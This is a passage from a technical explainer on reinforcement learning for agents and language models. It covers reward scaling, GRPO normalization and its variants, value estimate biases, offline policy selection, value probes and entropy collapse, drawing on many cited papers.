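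Reward scale still matters with Adam. When rewards are larger, a value network has to learn to output larger numbers. If its prediction is a single weight that starts at 0 and Adam moves it by about 0.001 per step, it reaches a target of 1 after about 1,000 steps and a target of 100 after about 100,000. Many programs also train one network on several losses at once. Multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies a squared value loss by about 10,000, but it multiplies the policy's loss by only 100, or leaves it unchanged if the code normalizes the advantages. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so it doesn't correct this change in the losses' relative weights.

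A constant factor is also easier to cancel than a scale that varies. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to predict numbers up to 1,023, except that every thousandth number was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a very small step size to remain stable on the large numbers, so it learned the others slowly. RMSprop, which divides gradients in much the same way as Adam, did about as well as ordinary gradient descent, and PopArt did much better than both.

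The size of the reward can determine whether an agent becomes competent, but that doesn't mean larger rewards produce agents that pursue their goals harder. The best reward scale depends on the network and the code, and it is often small.

### How GRPO cancels the scale for language models

Developers of language models often use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which needs no value network. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and a grader gives each one a reward. The advantage of an answer is

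(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose one of eight answers is right. If right answers get 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The right answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or 2.65, and each wrong one has −0.38. If right answers get 100 instead, the mean is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 33.1, so the advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38. Rewards of 1,001 for right answers and 1,000 for wrong ones would also give these advantages.

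This cancellation happens before the optimizer runs. It also means that larger rewards don't outweigh a KL penalty if the code adds the penalty to the loss separately, as is usual in GRPO. The formula in the previous section, which divides the reward by the penalty's weight, assumes that the rewards keep their scale.

The division can also enlarge tiny differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group in which one reward is slightly higher than the others, which are all equal. However small the gap, the advantages are the same as for one right answer among wrong ones, as long as the small constant that the code adds to the denominator is negligible. Seven answers with a reward of 0.500 and one with 0.501 would therefore push the model as hard as seven failures and one success. If the gap is only grading noise, the push is full-sized but in a random direction.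 Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts avoids this, because a group with small differences then gets small advantages.

### The size of a GRPO update

Each answer has its own advantage, so we have to add up the effects of these advantages to find how strongly a whole group changes the model. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this total for rewards of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

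Let G be the number of answers and k the number of right ones, with at least one right and one wrong. The mean reward is k/G. Right answers are (G − k)/G above the mean and wrong ones are k/G below it, which gives a standard deviation of √(k(G − k))/G. Dividing the differences by this number gives the advantages:

- √((G − k)/k) for each right answer
- −√(k/(G − k)) for each wrong answer

Each answer also has a score, the direction in which the weights should move to make that answer more likely. GRPO multiplies each score by the answer's advantage and takes the average over the group. The right answers make up a fraction k/G of the group, so they contribute k/G × √((G − k)/k) times their average score. This simplifies to √(k(G − k))/G. The wrong answers contribute the same number with a minus sign, times their own average score. The update is therefore

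√(k(G − k))/G × (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers)

The first factor is again the standard deviation. The differences between rewards would contribute it twice, but the code divides by it once, so one factor remains. The numbers for a group of eight are as follows.

| Right answers | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Multiplier in GRPO | Multiplier without the division |
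|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The lone right answer has the largest advantage, but the evenly split group has the largest multiplier. A group with eight right answers has the highest possible reward but no effect on the model, because every answer gets the same reward, as every option does in Agent A's room. The standard deviation of the group's rewards is zero, so in practice the code sets the advantages to zero or discards the group.

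Bay and Yearick call the multiplier the length of the update, but this is exact only if the difference between the two average scores has a length of 1, as it does in their one-parameter example. In a language model, that difference varies from prompt to prompt. The formula also covers only the first step after the model writes the answers, and leaves out the KL penalty and PPO-style limits on how far a policy can move.

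*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a large advantage as a sign of strong learning. It analyses what happens if a developer adds artificial answers with a reward of zero to a group in which all the real answers are right. By its formula, adding one such answer to eight right ones gives each right answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives each 0.97. The advantage keeps growing as the developer adds more, even though the model's own answers don't change. The paper concludes that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance.

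### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Dr. GRPO (GRPO Done Right), a popular variant, subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is the square of GRPO's. It also keeps the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0 and 100 would make its multipliers 100 times larger than rewards of 0 and 1 would. DAPO, another popular variant, keeps the division but discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and samples replacements. Both variants also make other changes, such as to how they treat long answers.

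The division affects how much the model learns from each prompt. In the table, a group with half its answers right has 2.3 times the multiplier of a group with one right answer without the division, but only 1.5 times with it. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. With very large groups, raising the success rate from 5% to 6% counts for more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

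Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems for which other researchers had recorded how often a Llama model solved each one in 64 attempts. With very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3% in a simulation with 6,000 prompts. This is because the eight attempts at such a problem often all succeed or all fail, which produces no update.

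If a model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that all G answers are right or all are wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. By this formula, 44% of groups on Big-Math produce no update when G is 8. In the simulation, this proportion rose as the model mastered more prompts, so the average reward went up while fewer prompts affected the model. But the simulation used one adjustable number per prompt instead of a language model, so it mainly confirms that the formulas describe training correctly under their own assumptions.

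Even in mixed groups, the advantages are biased for very hard and very easy prompts. If a model succeeds once in a hundred tries, a right answer is about 10 standard deviations above the true mean. But a mixed group of eight contains at least one right answer, so GRPO can't give that answer an advantage above 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of right answers on extremely hard prompts and overestimates it on extremely easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

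### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards together, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. Suppose each reward is worth one point and the model writes two answers per prompt. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the better answer then meets both requirements instead of one. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so totals of 0 and 2 instead give sums of −1.41 and 1.41. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch, which preserves these differences between groups.

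A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO to use software tools, scored 30.2% for accuracy and used the correct format 76.3% of the time, averaged over five runs. With GDPO, the figures were 32.8% and 80.7%. With GRPO without the division, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never used the correct format.

This failure may have occurred because the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. When answers in a group differed only in format, the division scaled up those differences to match the scale of correctness differences in other groups. Without the division, groups with large differences in correctness dominated the updates. Liu and colleagues say only that removing the division can make training unstable.

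A second experiment shows that total reward can be misleading. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, training with GRPO reduced the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 2.1%. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%, yet the average total reward, calculated with the training formula, rose from about 0.70 to 1.48.

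Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers after GRPO by less than half a percentage point. There was a clear change only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right. GRPO's division probably contributes, because in a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, only length affects the advantages and the weight cancels. But GDPO, which applies the weights after dividing, was also insensitive to them, so the division can't be the whole explanation. Giving the length reward only to correct answers was more effective. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit.

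### When omitting the division helps

The evidence on the division seems contradictory because small differences between rewards mean different things in different experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a Llama model on 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Another network scored the answers on a continuous scale, so two equally good answers would usually get slightly different scores. Omitting the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing benchmark. Li and colleagues explain that the division turned small random differences into full-sized advantages.

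For mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, they found that the division made little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1 billion parameters after 80 training steps. The standard version reached 52.6% accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The average gap between the two versions is smaller than the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs, and longer training might give a clearer result.

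In the tool-use experiment, by contrast, the small differences were real, because an answer either had the correct format or did not. The division seems to help when small differences carry information and to hurt when they are noise, so an assessor needs to know how the grader produced the scores.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Subtracting the group's mean is usually harmless, but it can weaken or cancel a reward that depends on the rest of the group. For example, a developer might add a bonus for answers that differ from each other. With two answers per prompt, both get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi et al., 2026) proves that with eight answers, such a bonus keeps only 3/7 of its intended weight.

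They also trained a model to reproduce the range of human opinions on survey questions, with two answers per question. After GRPO with a reward for matching the human distribution, the model gave mostly the majority answer, and its squared error relative to the human responses rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08.

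### What to find out before reading a logged reward

An assessor first needs to know whether the program logged the reward before or after rescaling it. If a Ms. Pac-Man log shows a total of 10 after clipping, the agent may have eaten ten pellets or ten ghosts, which are worth far more points. If the program divides rewards by a running standard deviation, the same logged number can stand for different rewards early and late in training. The record should therefore include the original rewards and any constants or running statistics used to rescale them.

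A log of normalized advantages is even less informative, because the advantages in every mixed group add up to zero and the formula fixes their spread, whatever the model does. The assessor has to find out whether the code divides by the standard deviation and, if so, whether it does this for each group or for the whole batch. They also need to know whether the code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalizing or adds it to the loss later, because the penalty keeps its full weight when rewards get larger or smaller only if the code adds it to the loss.

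For language models, the assessor needs to know which groups the average reward includes. Suppose a model always solves half of its prompts and solves the other half 50% of the time. Its average reward over all prompts is 0.75. If the program discards groups in which all the answers get the same reward and logs only the rest, the average is 0.5. With eight answers per group, the logged average can never exceed 0.875, even if the model fails only one answer in a thousand.

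When training uses several rewards, the assessor needs a separate record of each, because the total can rise while accuracy falls. The weights in the configuration file are a poor substitute for these records, because halving a weight may change almost nothing. An assessor comparing two trained models can avoid most of these problems by running both on the same prompts and scoring all their answers with the same original reward function.

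## What value estimates reveal about an agent

A value estimate is a forecast of the return, so it reflects both how good the agent's situation is and what the agent will do. In the ten-fork maze, the true value for Agent B, which always takes the rewarded route, is 1 at every fork. An agent that chose by coin flip would expect only 1/1,024 at the first fork, so almost all of B's value there comes from the turns it will take. At the last fork, the coin-flipper would expect 1/2, so half of B's value comes from its position. Someone who sees only the number 1 can't separate the two parts. Agent A's value of 1,000 comes entirely from its situation.

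A trained network's value estimates may also be wrong. How much the errors matter depends on whether the agent uses the estimates to choose actions or only to learn.

### The action gap

Suppose one agent estimates that its two actions are worth 1,000.0 and 999.9, while another estimates 0.2 and 0.0. If both agents always take the action with the higher estimate, they are equally decisive. If both use a softmax with a temperature of 1, the first agent picks its better action 52.5% of the time and the second picks its better action 55.0% of the time, so the agent with the smaller estimates is slightly more selective.

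*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best action and the second best. The gap is 0.1 for the first agent and 0.2 for the second. Adding the same number to every action's value, as potential-based shaping does, leaves the gap unchanged.

The gap also determines how accurate the estimates have to be. If the first agent underestimates the value of the better action by 0.06 and overestimates the value of the other by 0.06, it picks the wrong action, even though each error is less than 0.01% of the value. The second agent would still choose correctly with errors of that size.

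The gap between the values of two actions can be small even when the agent's behaviour matters a lot. Bellemare and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of moving the agent permanently to a bad state, whose value they set so that eating is worse than abstaining by a small amount ε. This gap is the value lost by eating once and abstaining ever after, because a Q-value under the optimal policy assumes optimal behaviour after the first action. An agent that eats at every opportunity loses nearly twice as much when the discount factor is close to 1. In Atari games, where agents typically choose an action 15 times a second, a single bad action is often easy to correct, so the gaps can be small even when a bad policy would be disastrous.

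Bellemare and colleagues also trained agents with a rule that widens the action gaps. For each action, the rule lowers DQN's learning target by a fraction α of the difference between the best action's estimate and that action's own. The target for the best action stays the same, and the targets for the others fall further the lower their estimates are. These agents scored significantly higher than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and significantly lower on one. In a recorded game of Space Invaders, they had much larger action gaps than DQN but lower and more realistic value estimates.

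The agents with lower values therefore played better, but the gap doesn't measure how hard an agent optimizes. With exact estimates, the rule divides every gap by 1 − α, so an α of 0.9 makes the gaps ten times larger without changing which action is best. Multiplying all the rewards by ten does the same. Gaps are comparable only between agents with the same reward scale and learning rule.

### Critics that only help with learning

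PPO and similar methods usually train one network as the policy (the actor) and another (the critic) to estimate V, which the training code uses to compute advantages. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, tested how accurate such critics are on simulated robots. The critics predicted their training targets well, even on unseen data, but the code builds these targets partly from the critic's own earlier estimates. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the estimates differed from the actual returns by about 50%, yet the agents kept improving.

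For example, suppose a coin-flipping agent is learning at the last fork of the maze, where the correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives 0. The agent is more likely to turn correctly when the correct turn's logit exceeds the wrong turn's by a larger gap. After each attempt, the training code subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward to get the advantage. Ignoring the step size, it then adds half the advantage to the gap if the agent turned correctly, or subtracts half the advantage if it turned wrongly.

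| Critic's estimate | Change after a correct turn | Change after a wrong turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 (50% too high) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0 (no critic) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 50 | 0.25 |

The average is the same in every row, so the critic's error doesn't change what the agent learns on average. It changes how much the updates vary. With an estimate of 100, the agent would need a huge number of attempts before the average became visible through the noise. (Many programs also use the critic's estimates for later states in place of part of the return, and errors in those estimates can change the average too.)

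A critic can predict returns poorly and still be essential to training. Ilyas and colleagues found that a more accurate value function, fitted to five million samples, would have made the updates much less noisy. The inaccurate critic reduced the noise only a little, but this made a large difference, and agents trained without any baseline got just over a tenth as much reward.

Once a PPO agent is trained, the actor alone chooses its actions. An engineer could delete the critic, or make it output a million in every state, and the agent would take the same actions given the same random numbers. If the actor and critic share some layers, the engineer has to keep those, but can still remove the part that outputs the value. A high value from this kind of critic can't show that the trained agent optimizes hard, because the agent's actions don't depend on it.

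### Agents that act on their estimates

DQN chooses actions using its Q-network, with no separate actor. Apart from an occasional random action, it takes the one with the highest Q-value. Only the order of the estimates affects that choice, so adding 1,000 to all of them or multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

Agents that search ahead, such as AlphaZero, use values to guide the search. AlphaZero's network estimates how good positions a few moves ahead are, and the search spends more time on moves that lead to good ones. The search rule also adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. If an engineer multiplied the values by ten but left the bonus alone, the search would settle sooner on the moves that already looked good. The scale of rewards matters with an entropy bonus for the same reason.

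DDPG lies between PPO and DQN. It has an actor, but trains it to output actions that the critic rates highly. An engineer can delete the critic after training, but the critic's mistakes will already have affected the actor.

### Why estimates drift upwards

Agents that learn by maximizing their own value estimates tend to overestimate. DQN's target for an action includes the discounted value of the next state, which it estimates as the highest Q-value there. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the network's errors are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten is usually well above zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that the highest error averages (m − 1)/(m + 1) for m actions, which is 1/3 for two actions and 0.82 for ten.

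The excess then spreads to earlier states, because the inflated number becomes part of the target for the previous state, whose estimate becomes part of the target for the state before that. If errors of the same size kept arising at every step, the excess would build up to 99 times its original size with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent could then estimate its discounted future reward at about 81 even if the environment gave no rewards.

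Bellemare and colleagues point out that this bias is strongest when the Q-values are close together, so it would be especially strong in a place like Agent A's room.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's value estimates with the discounted returns that its best policies actually got. DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games, by varying amounts. In Pong, the overestimation was slight and the agent still played optimally. The researchers explain that overestimating every value by the same amount would not make the policy worse, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so far that the researchers had to plot them on a logarithmic scale, and the agents' scores fell at the same time. Using the estimates to measure how strongly these two agents were optimizing would therefore have suggested improvement while their play was getting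 worse.

To reduce overestimation, Double DQN uses one network to pick the best next action and an older copy of that network to estimate its value. If the first network overrates an action but the copy doesn't, the error no longer inflates the target. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score across games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. The effect varied between games. Asterix improved from 70% to 180%, but the raw score in Centipede dropped from about 8,300 to 4,100.

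Double DQN's older copy of the network resembles the current one, so the two still share many errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, instead trained two Q-functions separately, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

Agents with a separate actor have the same problem, as Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, show for DDPG. The process has a feedback loop:

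1. The critic overrates some actions by chance.
2. Training moves the actor towards the actions that the critic rates highly, including the overrated ones.
3. The critic's next targets include its own estimates for the actor's new actions, so the excess spreads to earlier states.
4. The actor moves further in the same direction.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured overestimation by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. On the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, the estimates were clearly too high throughout training. Double DQN's remedy helped little because the actor changes slowly, which leaves the older copy of the network too similar to the current one. The paper's own method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. This can cause underestimation,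 but according to the paper that is much less harmful, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error.

### Estimates that are low on purpose

Some methods go further and deliberately lower the estimates. They are common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try an action to check whether its estimated value is right. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which adds a penalty on high Q-values to the training loss so that the estimate of the policy's expected value is below the true value.

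*Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) compares two cautious methods, CQL and CBOP, on recorded data from Hopper. The numbers below are average differences between the estimated value and the true discounted return.

| Recorded data | CQL | CBOP |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed experience from an agent still in training | −143 | −172 |
| Experience from a mediocre agent and an expert | −80 | −114 |

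CBOP's value estimates were further below the true values in both cases, yet its policies performed significantly better. DQN overestimates value and CBOP underestimates it because their designers chose different learning rules, and a higher estimate does not mean a more capable agent in either case.

### A better fit with a worse policy

Unless the network can match the true values exactly, even the most accurate estimates it can produce may imply the wrong actions. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) shows this with an example that has only two states.

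State 1 gives a reward of 0 and state 2 gives a reward of 1. In either state, one action leads to state 2 with probability 2/3 and to state 1 otherwise, while the other action has these probabilities reversed. Under the best policy, the agent always takes the first action and spends two thirds of its time in state 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 6 for state 1 and 7 for state 2.

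Now suppose the value function has only one adjustable weight, w, and has to estimate 2w for state 1 and w for state 2. Training looks for the weight with the smallest average squared error, counting each state by how often the agent visits it:

1/3 × (2w − 6)² + 2/3 × (w − 7)²

The minimum is at w = 13/3, where the estimates are about 8.67 for state 1 and 4.33 for state 2, which is the wrong order. An agent that acted on these estimates would take the action that usually leads to state 1, and its average reward per step would fall from 2/3 to 1/3.

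Any negative weight would give the right order. With w = −1, the estimates are −2 and −1, and an agent that acted on them would behave perfectly. But their average squared error is 64, compared with 7.1 for the best fit. Baxter and Bartlett prove that the best weight is positive for every discount factor, so the problem doesn't depend on the choice of 0.9.

The example is artificial, since a second weight would be enough to represent both values exactly. Real networks have millions of weights, but they also have far more states to fit. Squared error measures how far the estimates are from the true values, but the policy depends only on which side of a boundary the estimates fall on.

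### Ranking policies by estimated value

In offline reinforcement learning, engineers often train many policies and have to choose one without running any. The obvious method is to pick the policy with the highest estimated value. Because the candidates share a task and reward function, choosing this way is a fair test of whether the estimates are informative.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) trained 256 policies per task on simulated robots, using three methods with different settings. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value. Nearly all the value estimates from training were too high. On tasks with a humanoid robot, the policies trained with a method called D4PG had the highest estimates but performed worst.

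The other two methods, behaviour cloning and critic-regularized regression (CRR), keep the policy close to the recorded actions. D4PG lets the policy move freely towards whatever actions the critic rates highly, so the policy can settle on actions that were never recorded. The data can't correct the critic's estimates for those actions.

Paine and colleagues got better rankings by training a new critic for each finished policy, a procedure called fitted Q evaluation. Because the policy stays fixed, it can't learn to exploit the new critic's errors. They scored each ranking by its rank correlation with the actual values, where 1 means the order is the same and 0 means there is no relationship. The rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR. It remained quite low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks, as did the correlation across all three methods together.

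Zhang and Jiang (2021) later found that the success of picking the agent with the highest average Q-value depends heavily on the task (*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The rule worked well on Pong and on the control problems Pendulum and LunarLander, but failed badly on Seaquest and Acrobot. Training the candidates with CQL, which is supposed to prevent overestimation, gave similar results on Atari games. For robots with separate actors and critics, none of the simple rules they tried consistently beat a random ranking. They observed that the actor often converges long before the critic, so the critic may still be inaccurate when the policy is finished. Fitted Q evaluation again helped on these robots.

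Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, are more pessimistic. They used fitted Q evaluation to rank 90 policies on Atari data and found a poor correlation with actual performance. On Breakout and Seaquest, neither this method nor their own consistently beat choosing a policy at random. Both methods did much better on simple control problems when the data covered the relevant situations well.

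They also prove that choosing the best policy is, in the worst case, as hard as measuring a policy's value. Suppose an engineer has a reliable method for choosing between policies. To measure one policy's value, the engineer can add an opening choice between a fixed reward and following that policy, then use the method to find which is better. Repeating this with higher or lower fixed rewards narrows down the policy's value. In the worst case, the data needed to measure the value grows exponentially with the length of the task.

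Another way to choose is by consistency, meaning how close each estimate is to the reward plus the estimate for the next state. This test can err in the opposite direction, by favouring smaller estimates. Liu and colleagues consider a network whose estimates are 100 times the optimal values. It always picks the best action, but its estimates look very inconsistent, so the test would prefer a network with the right scale and some random errors. In Breakout, the test tended to favour policies from early in training, probably because their value estimates were still small and so had small inconsistencies.

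These results support a limited use of estimated values, which can rank policies well when the policies stay close to the recorded data and a separate procedure evaluates each one after training. An engineer who instead compares the critics produced by different training methods may pick the worst policy.

### Forecasts and contributions

Value estimates are useful as forecasts. If a robot's estimate drops sharply halfway through a delivery, and the critic has been accurate in similar situations, the operator has a good reason to check on the robot, whether the cause is a blocked corridor or the robot's own mistake.

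An assessor can estimate the agent's own contribution by subtracting the estimated value of a baseline policy from the agent's estimated value at the same state. Agent C follows the signs at the first nine forks of the maze and flips a coin at the last. Its true value at the first fork is 1/2, compared with 1/1,024 for a baseline that flips a coin at every fork, so nearly all of the value comes from C's choices. At the last fork, both values are 1/2 and the difference is zero, because C also flips a coin there. The difference is still in units of reward, and both estimates have to be accurate.

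### Value probes in language models

Many language models have no critic after training, and some methods, such as GRPO, never use one. Researchers can still look for value information inside the model by training a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value is the model's probability of answering correctly.

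The probes worked about as well with less than 1% of the activations in a layer as with all of them. Their predictions were only moderately accurate before the model had written anything. At the end of the answer, they usually gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one in more than 80% of pairs. The most important positions, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons, overlapped between datasets and between two models with the same base model far more than chance would predict.

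A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over the four layers they tried. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero left accuracy at 74.6%. In one of the four layers, disabling the value neurons cut accuracy on MATH500 by 38 percentage points but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4.

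This suggests the neurons matter for reasoning, but not necessarily because they represent value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say the neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations, which could be important for other reasons. Choosing neurons by another standard measure of importance also reduced accuracy, to 65.8% on average.

They also trained probes to detect sudden changes in value from one paragraph of an answer to the next. The probes' signal rose when the model found a key step and fell when it made a logical error. They used this signal to guide a search through possible solutions, so value information can be useful in practice without any assumption about the model's goals.

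A low estimate from such a probe could mean that the question is hard, that the model lacks the skill to answer it, or that the model is about to give up early. Even a perfect probe would give the same estimate in all three cases if the chance of success were the same. The estimate would also be separate from anything the model writes about what it values.

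## What token probabilities and distance from the starting model reveal

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so an assessor can get these probabilities without training a critic or a probe. Comparing them with the starting model's shows how far training has moved the model. Both measurements can be exact, but neither is enough to tell whether the model has moved towards a goal.

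### Logits and temperature

A single logit has no meaning by itself, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities depend on both the differences between logits and the sampling temperature, a number that the program running the model divides every logit by before applying the softmax. This temperature applies when the model generates text, unlike the temperature that weights an entropy bonus during training. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the results are as follows.

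| Sampling temperature | Probability of the likelier token |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.55 |

The network is the same in every row. At a temperature of zero, programs always pick the most likely token, so any model appears to put all its probability on one token.

### Confidence in a token, an answer and an outcome

A token can have a probability near 1 because grammar requires it, as with the bracket that closes an expression, or because of habit, as with a stock phrase that opens every answer. The model may also have memorized the answer. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the Qwen-Math models had seen many problems from MATH500, a common mathematics test, before they were tested on it, so they may answer those problems confidently without solving them.

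Confidence in the next token also differs from confidence that an answer is true and from confidence in reaching an outcome. Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug. After writing a function's name, it gives the opening bracket a probability of 0.999. It may put the probability that it has found the real cause of the bug at only 0.6, and the probability that its fix will pass the tests at 0.9, because the tests miss many wrong fixes. If passing the tests gives a reward of 1, the 0.9 is a value estimate.

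Token probabilities can understate or overstate a model's confidence in its answer. A model that always names Canberra as the capital of Australia might start half its answers with "Canberra" and half with "The", so each token gets a probability of only 0.5. Another model might make a mistake early in a calculation and then give the wrong result a probability of 0.99, because that result follows from what it has already written. To measure confidence in the answer itself, an assessor can sample many complete answers and count how many agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

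### Entropy during reinforcement learning

The entropy of an even choice between two tokens is 0.69 nats, and it falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 0.99. Developers usually report the average entropy over all the tokens in a model's answers.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that this average drops sharply early in training unless developers do something to keep it up. According to leonericsson (2025), a blogger who summarized the paper under the same title, the experiments covered eleven models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula:

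R = −a × e^H + b

In the equation R = −a·e^H + b, R is performance on test problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. When H reaches zero, e^H is 1, so performance cannot rise above b − a. The paper concludes that models gain performance by losing entropy and stop improving when they have none left.

Their explanation is that entropy falls when the model already favours the actions with high advantages. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the common answer is right, training might raise it to 95%, which lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats. If the rare answer is right, training might raise it to 20%, which increases the entropy to 0.50 nats. With more training towards the rare answer, entropy would keep rising until the two answers were equally likely, and then fall. In the experiments, the more likely actions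 mostly had the higher advantages, so entropy fell steadily.

The formula describes training without intervention. Cui and colleagues also tried penalizing changes to the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, entropy then stayed more than ten times higher than with plain GRPO. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.8 with plain GRPO.

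Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, got a similar result with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept improving and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. They also found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark, 0.09 on MATH500 and 0.63 on a test of instruction following, so falling entropy is not a reliable sign of improvement.

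Entropy collapse was still a practical problem in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. Training concentrated the policy on actions that had succeeded, so the agent tried fewer alternatives and was less likely to find better ones. Very high entropy is also a failure, because the policy becomes incoherent. Raising the sampling temperature is a common remedy for collapse, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that it often doesn't work.

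### Falling entropy under random rewards

Entropy can fall even when there is nothing to learn. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems but decided each reward by a virtual coin flip. Entropy fell steadily when they used clipping, a limit in PPO and GRPO on how much a token's probability can change before the model writes new answers. Without clipping, entropy rose.

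With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can gain 0.16, but one with a probability of 0.001 can gain only 0.0002, which makes it hard for rare tokens to catch up. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that limiting increases in probability lowers entropy, while limiting decreases raises it. They trace this to the fact that pretrained models already put most of their probability on a few tokens. Two developers could therefore start with the same model and rewards but end up with different entropies because of one setting in the code.

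Random rewards sometimes improve test scores. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a Llama model trained without clipping improved its MATH500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable and performance dropped sharply. They found that stronger models were more likely to benefit. On harder problems, a weaker model may give most of its probability to wrong answers, and a further fall in entropy can entrench them.

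### Low entropy and goals

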